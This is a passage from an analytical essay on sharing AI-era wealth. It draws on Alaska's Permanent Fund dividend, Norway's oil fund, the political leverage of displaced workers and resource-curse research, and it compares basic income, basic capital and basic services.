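Each spring, Alaska's legislators divide the same money between schools and dividends. In one year, budget staff calculated that the state could afford a dividend of about \$1,535 and \$680 more per pupil (Juneau Empire, *Balanced state budget next year can include a $1,535 PFD*). A formula dividend of \$3,688 would have left a deficit of more than \$1.2 billion. In 2026 the governor proposed \$3,650, the first House draft had no dividend, and the two chambers agreed on \$1,000 plus the energy payment. Sabbatini describes such late bargaining as usual. Schools were also due to receive \$115 million of the extra oil revenue that resulted from war that year (Smith (2026), *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*).

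After inflation, Alaska's spending on state agencies was 16.6% lower in the 2026 budget than in 2015, so legislators who reduced the dividend were mostly protecting what remained of existing services.

Alaska could also have raised taxes. It repealed its income tax in 1980 and has not brought it back. Keithley's *The PFD debate* describes a House debate in which Representative Foster asked, "Why do we ask low-income Alaskans to take the hit?" Keithley also quotes Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, who calls a dividend cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed". In 2026 the dividend was about \$2,700 per person below the formula amount, or \$10,800 for a family of four. That is 22% of a \$50,000 income but only 2% of a \$500,000 income. High earners therefore lose much less from a smaller dividend than they would from an income tax that raised the same amount.

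Defenders of the cuts reply that some of each dividend leaves Alaska as federal tax. Keithley answers that other ways of raising the money would still cost Alaskans less. He argues elsewhere that the cuts benefit non-residents and oil companies, who would pay some of the alternative taxes. Keithley is an advocate, but his point about who bears the cost follows from simple arithmetic.

Cutting the dividend is also procedurally easier than introducing an income tax. A new tax requires legislators to pass a bill that their opponents can attack by name. The state pays a dividend only if legislators approve the money, so they can cut the payment by putting a smaller number in a budget they must pass anyway.

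### Work and poverty

Alaska is useful for studying how cash affects work because the payment is permanent and goes to nearly everyone. Jones and Marinescu compared the state with a synthetic control, the method that Greenaway-McGrevy used for Auckland. For employment, the control was a weighted average of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota, chosen to match Alaska before 1982. From 1982 to 2014, the employed share of Alaska's population was only 0.1 percentage points higher than the control's. The share working part-time was 1.8 points higher, mainly because more married women worked part-time.

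Studies of lottery winners suggest that money on this scale should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think people's spending of the dividend created enough local jobs to offset most or all of that. Their estimate of the dividend's effect on employment is too imprecise to establish this, because it is compatible with anything from a 3.0-point fall to a 3.3-point rise. In their analysis, employment held steady in businesses that serve local customers and fell in those that compete with firms elsewhere. This fits their explanation, but the stand-ins for Alaska in this test matched it poorly.

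The dividend was also small, averaging about \$1,500 a year per person (in 2010 dollars) or \$3,900 per household, so few people could have stopped working because of it. The OpenResearch trial, which did reduce work, paid \$1,000 a month. Alaska's experience is good evidence that a modest permanent supplement does not cause large numbers of people to stop working, but it provides little evidence about a payment large enough to live on.

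Even a modest payment matters to poor families. Berman and his colleague Random Reamey estimated in 2016 that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year. In 2025 the federal poverty line for a family of four in Alaska was \$40,190. Such a family's dividends equaled 10% of that amount, compared with the 38% they would have received under the formula. Fortune describes a mother of two whose family's three checks would cover a \$2,600 bill with a little left. Under the formula, the family would have received about \$11,400.

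### Popular enough to survive, but not to stop the cuts

Supporters of universal payments can point out that the dividend has survived every change of governor and every oil crash since 1982. In 2024 it went to 624,000 people, about 84% of the population. In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 40% of Alaskans said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives. A payment only to poor people would probably have had fewer defenders when the state ran deficits.

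Recipients are a large majority of voters, yet they have not been able to restore the formula. Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but the legislature repeatedly rejected his proposals to pay them. Elections may have given recipients a little leverage. From 2017 to 2026 the payment averaged about \$1,760 in years with a state election and \$1,230 in other years. But much of that gap comes from 2022, when high oil revenue helped pay for a record \$3,284. In 2020, also an election year, the dividend was smaller than in the years before and after.

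Voters may be divided, since the people who receive the dividend also send children to school, drive on state roads and would pay a new tax. Universality made the dividend hard to abolish because everyone would notice. It also meant that a small cut to each payment raised a lot of money and took the same number of dollars from every recipient. Broad support protected the existence of a payment but not its size, and a household that depended on the dividend would need both to be protected.

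### Norway's fund and the public budget

Norway also saves its oil wealth but pays no individual dividend. The state puts its net oil revenue into a fund worth about \$2 trillion, or roughly \$360,000 per Norwegian. Each year parliament transfers money from the fund to the national budget, where it covers about a quarter of spending. People receive their share as health care, education, pensions and other services.

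Norway's fund has less legal protection than Alaska's. An ordinary law governs it, and the limit on withdrawals is a guideline that parliament adopted in 2001. The guideline lets the government spend the fund's expected real return over time, which the government first estimated at 4% a year and lowered to 3% in 2017. A simple majority in parliament could change the guideline, but the main parties have broadly kept to it.

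One reason may be that Norway kept its income tax and a high sales tax. The fund adds to a tax system that already pays for most services, so a bad year for oil doesn't force parliament to choose between funding schools and sending checks. Cutting the benefit also means cutting a hospital or a pension, whose staff and users can organize against the cut. The drawback is that Norwegians can't decide individually how to use their share, and a government could spend the money badly without any citizen seeing a smaller bank deposit.

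### What an AI fund would need

A public fund that owned shares in AI companies could have the same problem as Alaska's if its founders protected the assets but not the payments. A later legislature could normally repeal the law that sets the payment, or leave it in place and pass a budget that ignores it, as Alaska's legislators do with the dividend formula. To make the payment more secure, the constitution would have to require it, state how to calculate it and exempt it from the yearly budget vote. In Alaska, such an amendment would need the approval of two thirds of each chamber and then a majority of voters. Voters could later reverse the guarantee, but legislators could not override it in a routine budget.

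The rule should also cover the whole withdrawal. Alaska has one rule for how much to withdraw and another for how much to pay residents, and nothing reconciles them. Alaska also keeps the fund's locked principal separate from its earnings. The budget staff estimated a 33% chance that the earnings reserve will be too small for a full withdrawal at some point in the next ten years, even though the principal is worth far more. A single account with a constitutional limit on yearly withdrawals would avoid that problem.

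A fund's size also limits the dividend it can pay. After half a century of growth, Alaska's fund could pay each recipient about \$6,400 a year if the state spent its entire annual withdrawal on dividends. Paying every American \$12,000 a year at the same 5% withdrawal rate would require a fund of about \$82 trillion.

If Alaska guaranteed residents a payment, it would still need money for public services. If its constitution reserved half of the 2026 withdrawal from the state's oil fund for residents, each would get about \$3,200, but the state would be almost \$1.2 billion short of funding the services the governor proposed. Alaska could fill that gap with an income tax because most of its adults still earn wages. A country where machines had replaced most paid work would have to raise the money from the owners of machines and land, or spend its fund's money on services first, as Norway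 does.

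## Whether people whose work is not needed keep political leverage

Alaskans who received the dividend could not get the full amount restored, even though they were a large majority of voters and most adults among them had jobs. People whose work nobody needed would have less leverage than they did to defend a payment or a low price.

### The cost of not paying

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays, that people whose work is not needed would probably lose their political leverage. In their account, governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those in power through elections or revolt. A government that relies on income tax gains when it builds a school, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, the school brings in nothing.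 The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and leave more of their people poor.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states also depend on citizens, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and that each of these groups can refuse to cooperate. Police officers, for example, may refuse to fire on protesters from their own towns. AI could take over much of this work, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it forms. This could happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect agencies and companies to replace people one task at a time, because the machines work better and organizations that keep relying on people lose to their competitors.

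Both arguments come down to a comparison. Those in power have a reason to pay for a transfer as long as

$$C < V + U + Y + M$$

$C$ is what the transfer costs them. The other letters are what they would lose by refusing: $V$ in votes, $U$ through unrest, $Y$ in output when people are too poor or angry to work, and $M$ in sales when people cannot afford to buy. In the invented example below, a transfer that covers a basket of necessities costs 100. If the basket becomes 48% cheaper, as in the first section's example, the same transfer costs 52.

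| | Votes | Unrest | Output | Custom | Total loss | Worth paying 100? | Worth paying 52? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 30 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 140 | Yes | Yes |
| Machines do the work | 30 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 80 | No | Yes |
| Machines also do the policing | 30 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 60 | No | Yes |
| Elections stop mattering too | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30 | No | No |

If labor has no value, automation removes the loss of output by definition. Its effect on the other three losses is open to dispute. The last column also shows that cheap necessities and transfers work well together, because people need less leverage to get someone else to pay for the basket when it costs less.

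Drago and Laine agree that the expense would be less of a problem in a very rich society, but they point out that greed and competition between states have no natural limit. A government that spends its AI revenue on a basic income might fall behind a rival that spends it on more AI.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a still worse outcome, which it presents as possible but extreme. If a few AI companies come to supply much of the world's thinking, they could threaten to cut off a country that displeases them, much as workers once could threaten to strike.

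These scenarios assume that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence, a premise that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes. People who still have leverage may use it to tax AI or slow it down. Displacement would probably hurt some well-organized and well-educated groups early, and Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* suggests that the real political backlash has not started yet.

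### Promises that outlast the threat

If displaced workers riot and the government agrees to pay them, it could stop paying once the riots end. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) calls this a commitment problem in its account of the work that won Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson that year's economics prize.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, use it to explain why European elites gave poor men the vote in the nineteenth century instead of just giving them money. In their model, the poor are organized well enough to overthrow the elite only in some years, each with probability $q$. In those years the elite can calm them with a transfer, and in quiet years it pays nothing. With the vote, the poor could set the tax themselves and collect the transfer every year. If they value a payment next year at $\beta$ times the same payment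 now, the elite's promise is worth this fraction of what the vote would bring them:

$$1 - \beta(1-q)$$

With $\beta$ at 0.95, the fraction depends heavily on how often the threat returns:

| Yearly chance of a serious threat | Value of the promise compared with the vote |
|---|---|
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 14.5% |
| 0% | 5% |

When threats of revolt are rare, the poor know that they will get little beyond the first payment, so they rebel unless the elite gives up control of taxation. When threats are frequent, the promise of further payments is enough to prevent a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

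British history fits the model fairly well. Parliament widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The Gini index of income inequality in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% by 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed, but they consider fear of revolution the main cause in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

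Automated surveillance and weapons would push $q$ toward zero. In a dictatorship, the model would then predict no transfers. Citizens of a democracy start from a much better position because they already have the vote, but the model assumes that nobody can take it away. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by arguing that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. In their later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, the elite's concessions depend on repression being difficult, and machines could make it easy.

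### People who already live without work

Governments already support many people whose work they do not need. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, observe that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to destitute, disabled and, above all, old people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots able to do nearly any job.) They see nothing that would inherently prevent such transfers from continuing indefinitely. A rich person who stops paying taxes faces courts funded by other rich people, each of whom would face the same courts if they stopped paying. Still, they understand why people would want a firmer guarantee than this balance among the wealthy.

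Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, thinks ordinary welfare programs are enough. Americans move from a job to joblessness more than 60 million times a year, and unemployment benefits, child allowances and public health care can make these moves fairly painless. He would also tax concentrated profits and expand public ownership. He doubts that a few AI companies could collect most of the national income, since one website lets customers switch among about 650 language models, many of them free to run. Such competition would limit AI companies' profits, but it would not give jobless people an income, and the gains could go to others, such as landowners.

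Bruenig is right that the tools exist, but legislators have to keep using them, and voters have to support that. He cites a poll in which 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs and 17% wanted direct income support. Cash trials have met resistance too. Erika D. Smith (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy* that after Michael Tubbs, then a city mayor in California, began paying more than 100 residents, cities in 35 states started similar programs, and Republicans responded by trying to ban them.

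The record of American benefits is mixed. The table compares five of them by what happens when Congress does nothing.

| Benefit | If Congress does nothing | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security pensions | They rise with prices | They have risen with prices since 1975 |
| Cash aid for poor families | The federal grant stays at about its 1996 amount | The grant buys less than half as much |
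| Asset limit for disability aid | It stays at $2,000 | It has lost more than 60% of its value since 1989 |
| The larger child credit of 2021 | It ends after one year | It ended |
| Food aid and Medicaid | They continue | Congress cut both in 2025 |

Congress used to vote on each increase in Social Security, the public pension, but a 1972 law made the increases automatic. The government also pays the pensions without a yearly budget vote. By contrast, in 1996 Congress replaced a federal guarantee of cash for poor families with a grant to the states of about \$16.5 billion a year. States may use the grant for other purposes, and only about a quarter of the program's money now goes to basic cash aid. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that favors more generous benefits, calculates that the program reached 68 of every 100 poor families with children in 1996 and about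 21 in recent years.

Supplemental Security Income supports poor people who are old or disabled. Its monthly payment rises automatically along with Social Security, but its asset limit does not. A single person with more than \$2,000 in countable assets cannot receive the payment. Congress last raised that limit in 1989. If it had kept up with prices, it would be about \$5,500 today. Because it is so low, a recipient who saves for a used car can lose the payment.

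In 2021 Congress raised the tax credit for children to as much as \$3,600 and, for one year, gave the full amount even to parents with no earnings. Child poverty, measured after taxes and benefits, fell to 5.2% that year and rose to 12.4% in 2022, partly because other pandemic aid also ended. More than 35 million families had received monthly payments, but the Senate did not renew them. Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, wanted to restrict the credit to parents who worked.

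Food aid and Medicaid had no expiry date, so Congress had to act to shrink them, which it did in a 2025 law. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would cut federal spending over ten years by roughly \$190 billion for food aid and more than \$900 billion for Medicaid. The same law gave many people aged 65 and over a new \$6,000 tax deduction.

### Why pensioners did better

Employers have little need for most pensioners' work, so the threat of lost output cannot explain why Congress treated them better. Pensioners' votes are a more likely reason. In the 2024 presidential election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with just under half of those under 25. Workers also have reasons to support benefits for pensioners, because they expect to grow old and many would otherwise have to support their parents.

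The way Social Security is funded also helps protect it. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted workers to pay for it through a tax on their wages so that they would feel entitled to their pensions and no later politician could scrap the program. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no contractual right to the money, much as Alaska's court later ruled on the dividend. In 1983 Congress voted to trim pensions by raising the retirement age, but it gave people decades of notice.

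This counts against the strictest version of Drago and Laine's argument. A group can keep a large transfer for generations without offering any work, as long as elections still matter. Poor parents could offer more work than pensioners, yet they did worse at keeping their aid. Congress cut that aid partly to push them into jobs, a reason that would not apply if there were no jobs. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* similarly argues that automation should weaken the old objection that generous benefits discourage work.

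But rules written for an economy with plenty of jobs could stay in force for years. From January 2027, many adults on Medicaid will have to prove that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. States can request exceptions for areas with high unemployment, but the requests need approval.

Displaced workers might not have the advantages that pensioners have. An accountant who loses her job at 60 has paid into Social Security for decades, but a grandson who never finds a first job has paid nothing and would not meet the usual requirement of about ten years of paid work for a retirement pension. Taxes on wages also supply about 90% of Social Security's income. If total wages fell by half, Social Security, the best-protected American transfer, would lose almost half of its revenue, and Congress would have to find a new source of money just as more people were asking for help.

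### What oil money did to governments

Oil states come closest to the situation that Drago and Laine fear, because their governments can raise money without much help from their people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil and mineral wealth tends to make states less democratic. Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. The first is that oil income lets a government keep taxes low and hand out favors, so people demand less of a say. The second is that it pays for a larger security force. The third is that growth from oil may not bring the social changes, such as better education, that usually encourage democracy.

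In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding. Comparisons between countries can mislead, because something in a country's earlier history may explain both its dictatorship and its dependence on oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, often starting before they produced oil. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many of the tests they became more democratic. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and freedom.

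Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reply that the harm began only around the end of the 1970s, when governments took control of the oil income. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of it. A study that combines the two periods could miss the harm.

If that is right, it matters a great deal who receives the profits from AI. A government that owned the AI companies, or relied on taxes from them, would be freer to ignore its other taxpayers, much as oil states were after the 1970s. This is a problem for plans to pay everyone from a public fund. If the companies kept their profits instead, the government would still need other taxpayers, but the companies would have more money to spend on political influence.

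There is better evidence for the narrower claim that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Ross's later review of the research reaches this conclusion, according to Climate Diplomacy's summary in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. However, *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. Oil also doesn't necessarily destroy existing democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with capable officials before it found oil, and it stayed one. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

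Dictators with similar amounts of oil treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than \$8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who report these figures, attribute such differences to how much the rulers feared revolt. Oman's sultan had spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion in the province of Dhofar.

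The threat of unrest can win generous public services from a ruler who does not need people's taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that it would work against a ruler with advanced AI, who could spot most threats early and use drones against an uprising. Oil states have always needed human soldiers, so their history cannot show whether Drago and Laine are right. These states also expect their oil to run out one day, which gives them a reason to educate people for other work.

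A ruler might also pay people for his own benefit. Brookings' *Two reasons why rentier states would adopt universal basic income* proposes that oil governments give their revenue to citizens and then tax part of it back. People who see the money leave their accounts would watch how officials spend it. In Chad, 99% of non-wage health spending is lost before it reaches patients, so a ruler who recovered some of it could improve clinics and still have money left for himself. In the simple version of the article's model, however, rulers do not gain this way. Iran paid out its fuel revenue and then let inflation erode the payments, which fits Ross's account of governments buying calm better than it fits a government seeking public scrutiny.

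### Companies that need customers

Owners of automated companies might support transfers because they need someone to buy their products. Korinek and Juelfs reject this argument for the economy as a whole, because owners can buy from one another. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines which owners would want transfers and whether those owners would prevail.

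In his model, people buy goods in order of need, starting with food, buying one of each until their money runs out. AI has made skills worthless, so everyone earns the same from simple labor. Suppose each person earns \$100 and each good costs \$10 to make by the old method, which anyone can use, or \$4 by an automated method that one company owns. The owner charges \$10, the highest price at which nobody can undercut it. A tax on the owners' profits pays for an equal transfer to everyone.

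| Tax on profits | Payment per person | Goods each person buys | Profit on the 5th good | Profit on the 14th good | Total profit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 10.0 | $6.00 | $0 | $60 |
| 25% | $18 | 11.8 | $4.50 | $0 | $53 |
| 50% | $43 | 14.3 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $43 |

The company that makes the 14th good, perhaps a vacation, wants the transfer because otherwise nobody can afford its product, while the company that makes the fifth good, perhaps bread, sells the same amount either way and only loses from the tax. If the vacation company alone controlled policy, it would choose a payment just large enough for people to buy its product. If companies compete by offering money to politicians, the policy with the highest total profit wins. That policy is no tax, so the makers of necessities outbid everyone else and end the transfer.

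The threat of lost sales therefore protects a transfer only if the companies that would lose those sales hold power. It also protects only people who have some income besides the transfer. In the model, everyone still earns a wage from simple labor. If that wage fell to zero, these companies would have no sales and so no profits to tax, and the money for the transfer would have to come from landowners or from companies that sell to the rich.

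In this model, automation cuts the cost of making each good from \$10 to \$4, but the price stays at \$10 because competitors may not use the new method. If they could copy it, prices would fall to \$4 and a person's \$100 would buy 25 goods without any transfer. People could buy the same amount if the government taxed away all the profits and handed them out. But every owner would oppose a rule that let others copy the method.

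### How much leverage cheap necessities need

People with no political leverage can benefit from the leverage of powerful people who buy the same goods. This gives goods that many companies can make cheaply a protection that income transfers lack. A legislature can cut payments to the jobless without costing anyone else money, but it cannot make bread more expensive for them alone unless it stops them from shopping where others shop. Businesses such as hotels also help keep prices down, because they want cheap food and light bulbs as much as poor families do and have trade associations to lobby for low prices.

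This protection depends on competition. Three companies sold nearly all of America's insulin, and patients could not undercut them or stop buying. Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool for spreading the benefits of AI, but regulators would have to enforce it against companies that might by then be richer than most governments. Enforcing it where a few companies own an essential technique takes about as much political strength as passing a tax.

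Cheap necessities also depend on land and energy, for which powerful buyers are households' rivals instead of their allies. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities became unaffordable in a growing economy. Drago and Laine likewise expect landlords and energy companies to earn more than ever. To protect people's access, legislators would have to allow new power plants and homes or reserve some electricity for households, and wealthy bidders or nearby homeowners would oppose these measures.

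Owning necessities directly avoids some of these problems. A family with a paid-off house, solar panels and a vegetable garden doesn't depend on monthly payments or low market prices for most of what it uses, but it does need courts that will protect its property. Owners of AI companies need courts too, which gives them a reason to keep property law strong in general, but a government can protect some owners better than others. Between 1604 and 1914 the British Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts, which turned land with shared rights of use into private property. Many villagers had grazed animals or gathered firewood there at little or no cost. They lost a source of necessities that had never needed a budget vote, and for most of that period few of them could vote in parliamentary elections. A present-day family could lose its house if it had no income to pay the property tax.

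The table compares what protects each kind of support.

| What a household relies on | If legislators do nothing | What could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| A payment fixed in dollars | It loses value | Inflation or a smaller budget |
| A payment that rises with prices | It keeps its value while revenue lasts | A vote or a shrinking tax base |
| A subsidized price | It stays low at a growing public cost | A vote or a fiscal crisis |
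| A good that many companies make cheaply | It stays cheap | A tariff, a ban or a series of mergers |
| Housing or electricity that machines also need | It becomes more expensive | Richer bidders |
| A home the household owns | The household keeps it | Property tax or seizure |

People whose work is not needed would need much less political leverage to get cheap food, clothing, light and software than to get income transfers, because many competing companies can supply those goods. Getting cheap housing and electricity would take roughly as much leverage as getting transfers, and these two would make up most of a poor household's budget once everything else was cheap. Hospital care falls in between, because much of its cost comes from licensing and insurance rules that doctors and insurers would defend.

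A household with no income could not pay even low prices, so it would still need enough leverage to win a small transfer.

People have the most leverage before machines can replace them, so the order of reforms matters. If a city allows more homes while tenants still have jobs and votes, the homes built will remain even if those tenants later lose their influence, whereas a legislature can repeal a generous payment the year after passing it.

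## Proposals made for AI: dividends, free services and shares in capital

Most plans for sharing the gains from AI would give people money, or assets that earn money, and few would make housing, medicine or electricity cheaper.

### Who controls the machines

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give ordinary people over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and company shares that would earn most of the income if AI and robots did nearly all the work.

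| Design | What a person receives | What a person controls |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Gifts from the owners of machines | Nothing |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Regular cash from the government | A vote on taxes and laws |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares the state owns | A vote for the government that manages the shares |
| Universal basic capital (UBC) | Their own shares and the dividends | A shareholder's vote |
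| UBC with kill switches | Their own equipment and its earnings | A device that can shut the equipment down |

Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on charity. A basic income depends on the government's ability to tax companies, which may move abroad. If the state or a citizen owns shares in a company, they still receive dividends after it moves. Kill switches would give people more control, because they could turn off some of the machines, much as workers stop work in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and that a badly designed switch would be very dangerous. They include it to illustrate the strongest form of control.

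The ranking is not strict. A state fund that votes a large block of shares might influence a company more than millions of small shareholders who never vote. Control over an asset also doesn't guarantee the income from it. Alaska's legislature, for example, kept the state's fund intact but cut the dividend.

A government could also pay cash and let people buy shares if they want them. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons to hand out shares instead. People used to living on wages might save too little. Broad ownership might protect everyone by making it harder for a few rich owners to dominate politics. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, and can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors.

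A family behind on its rent would probably sell its shares if it could, so UBC plans often restrict sales. If the family cannot sell, its shares work like a cash payment that rises and falls with profits. In Korinek and Juelfs's survival condition, every design in the table raises non-labor income, $T$, rather than lowering the cost of staying alive, $c_0$.

### Free services for everyone

Universal basic services (UBS) would provide necessities directly. In 2017, University College London's Institute for Global Prosperity published a plan for Britain that listed seven services: health care, education, legal and democratic services, housing, food, transport and information. Britain already provided much of the first three free, so the new money would go to the other four.

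| Service | What the plan would add | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1.5 million rent-free social homes for people who need them most | £13 billion |
| Food | A third of the meals of 2.2 million households that struggle to afford food | £4 billion |
| Transport | Free local buses for everyone | £5 billion |
| Information | Basic phone and internet service and the television license | £20 billion |
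| **Total** | | **£42 billion** |

The total, £42 billion, was about 2.3% of Britain's output, and the plan would have paid for it by lowering the income at which people start paying income tax. If the government had instead divided the money equally among Britain's 66 million people, each would have received about £53 a month, too little to cover rent. The plan does more for the poorest than equal payments would because it gives homes and meals only to households in need, so these two services are not really universal.

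The economist Guy Standing, a longtime campaigner for basic income, objects that universal basic services let officials decide what people need. A free bus pass is worth little in a village without buses, while cash can pay for a bicycle repair or a neighbor's petrol. He supports good public services but thinks they should accompany a basic income rather than replace it.

The political economist Ian Gough defends UBS with a theory of human needs. He argues that needs differ from ordinary wants because meeting one need does not make up for neglecting another. Extra food or a bigger flat, for example, cannot replace a doctor for a sick child. He also thinks that public provision can often meet needs more fairly and cheaply than individual purchases. His argument is strongest for health care, where costs vary so much from person to person that an equal payment would be far too small for some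 people and unnecessary for others. It is weaker for food, because families know better than officials what they will eat. Milena Büchs, who studies welfare and sustainability at the University of Leeds, compared UBI with UBS and sees them as potential complements. People who get free health care still need money for goods such as clothes, and a cash payment does not ensure that there is a hospital nearby.

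Universal basic services make necessities cheap for users, but taxpayers still pay for them, as they do for Egypt's bread subsidy. Automation could lower that cost. If machines halved the cost of running buses, a city that ran its own free buses would keep the whole saving. If the city gave people cash for fares instead, passengers would gain only if the bus company cut its prices, and a company without competitors would pass on only part of the saving.

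This suggests providing services where sellers are few or needs are unequal, and cash where competition already keeps prices down. The British plan doesn't follow that rule closely, because nearly half of its cost is for information, and communication was the only necessity whose dollar price fell in the United States between 2000 and 2026.

### Why owners of hardware could receive nearly all income

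Where a government should get the money depends on who earns it once machines do the work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main taxes and transfers using one model. Production needs physical capital $K$, such as factories, computers and robots, and it needs instructions for operating them. The instructions can come from people ($H$) or from AI software:

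$$Y = F(K,\ G(H, AI))$$

Output $Y$ depends on both ingredients, and neither is useful without the other. Growiec and colleagues consider three scenarios:

- AI remains a tool that needs a human user. People's work limits production, so wages keep a stable share of income.
- AI takes over some essential tasks completely but cannot do others. People move into the remaining tasks, where they are scarce and well paid, as in Baumol's account of nurseries.
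- AI can do every essential task. Production no longer needs people, and wages shrink toward zero as a share of income.

In the third scenario, the owners of AI software do not receive most of the income, because software is easy to copy and the shortage is of machines to run it on. The table applies the paper's formula to convenient numbers to show what happens when instructions become plentiful.

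| Instructions per unit of machinery | Output per unit of machinery | Share of income going to owners of machinery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 80% |
| 19 | 1.90 | 95% |
| 99 | 1.98 | 99% |

In the last row, another copy of the software would add almost nothing to output, but another robot would add a lot. Producers therefore bid for robots and pay very little for software.

This result holds only if instructions keep growing faster than machinery. Growiec and colleagues also assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case the share going to machinery would settle below 100%. Workers would lose out either way, since AI would supply nearly all the instructions. But the difference determines whether a tax on software could still raise much money.

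Growiec and colleagues reach these conclusions about full automation, assuming that the government pays out any tax revenue equally as a UBI:

| Policy | Spreads ownership of capital? | Long-run effect on income inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Yes | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | No | Lower |
| Sale of permits to build computers and robots | No | Lower |
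| Tax on land or energy | No | Lower, but a weaker or less certain effect |
| Tax on consumption | No | Lower, but a weaker or less certain effect |
| Tax on the use of AI software | No | None |

A tax on AI use is sometimes called a token tax, after the small pieces of text that companies bill for. It could reduce inequality for a while, but its revenue would shrink as software became abundant.

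A high enough capital tax could give people the same income as universal basic capital (UBC). Growiec and colleagues expect UBC to work better in practice because, under a tax, owners keep the capital and can hide it, move it abroad or lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than their profits. UBC would have to prevent people from selling or accumulating holdings, or ownership would become concentrated again.

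Neither UBI nor UBC does much for a country whose machines belong to foreigners. The profits go abroad, so the local government has little to share unless it can tax them first. A poor country without its own AI industry might therefore gain more from cheap imported goods than from a dividend. Growiec and colleagues note that international coordination would make both policies more effective.

### What a payment should keep up with

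Growiec and colleagues warn that a fixed payment would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy. If the economy grew by 13% a year, as in Jones's fastest scenario, a fixed payment that started at a fifth of average income would fall to 6% of average income after ten years and less than 2% after twenty.

If prices stayed the same, a fixed payment would still buy as much bread after twenty years, but it would become inadequate for things that richer people can bid up, such as land. A payment tied to total output would avoid this, but it would still lag behind capital income if capital's share of output were rising. If output doubles while capital's share goes from 40% to 80%, a payment tied to output doubles, while capital income and any payment tied to it quadruple.

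*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) shows how much the choice of target affects taxes. In its model, AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace and raises the wages of workers who help build it, and the government taxes the second group to support the first. The invented figures below follow this pattern, with two groups of equal size that each earned \$100 a day before AI.

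| Stage | Pay of replaceable workers | Pay of AI builders | Tax on builders that restores the others to $100 | Tax on builders that shares the gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $80 | $130 | 15% | 19% |
| Middle | $50 | $200 | 25% | 38% |
| Late | $30 | $500 | 14% | 47% |

If the government only wants to restore replaceable workers' old standard of living, the necessary tax rises at first and later falls. The middle period is the hardest, because wages have dropped but the economy has not yet grown enough to make compensation cheap. If the government wants everyone to gain equally, it has to keep raising the tax.

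The survey by Growiec and colleagues is about inequality, which is a different problem from poverty. Their main measure, the variance of incomes, doesn't change when everyone gets the same payment. If one person has \$10,000 a year and another has \$90,000, giving each \$12,000 from outside more than doubles what the poorer one has to live on, but the gap between them is still \$80,000.

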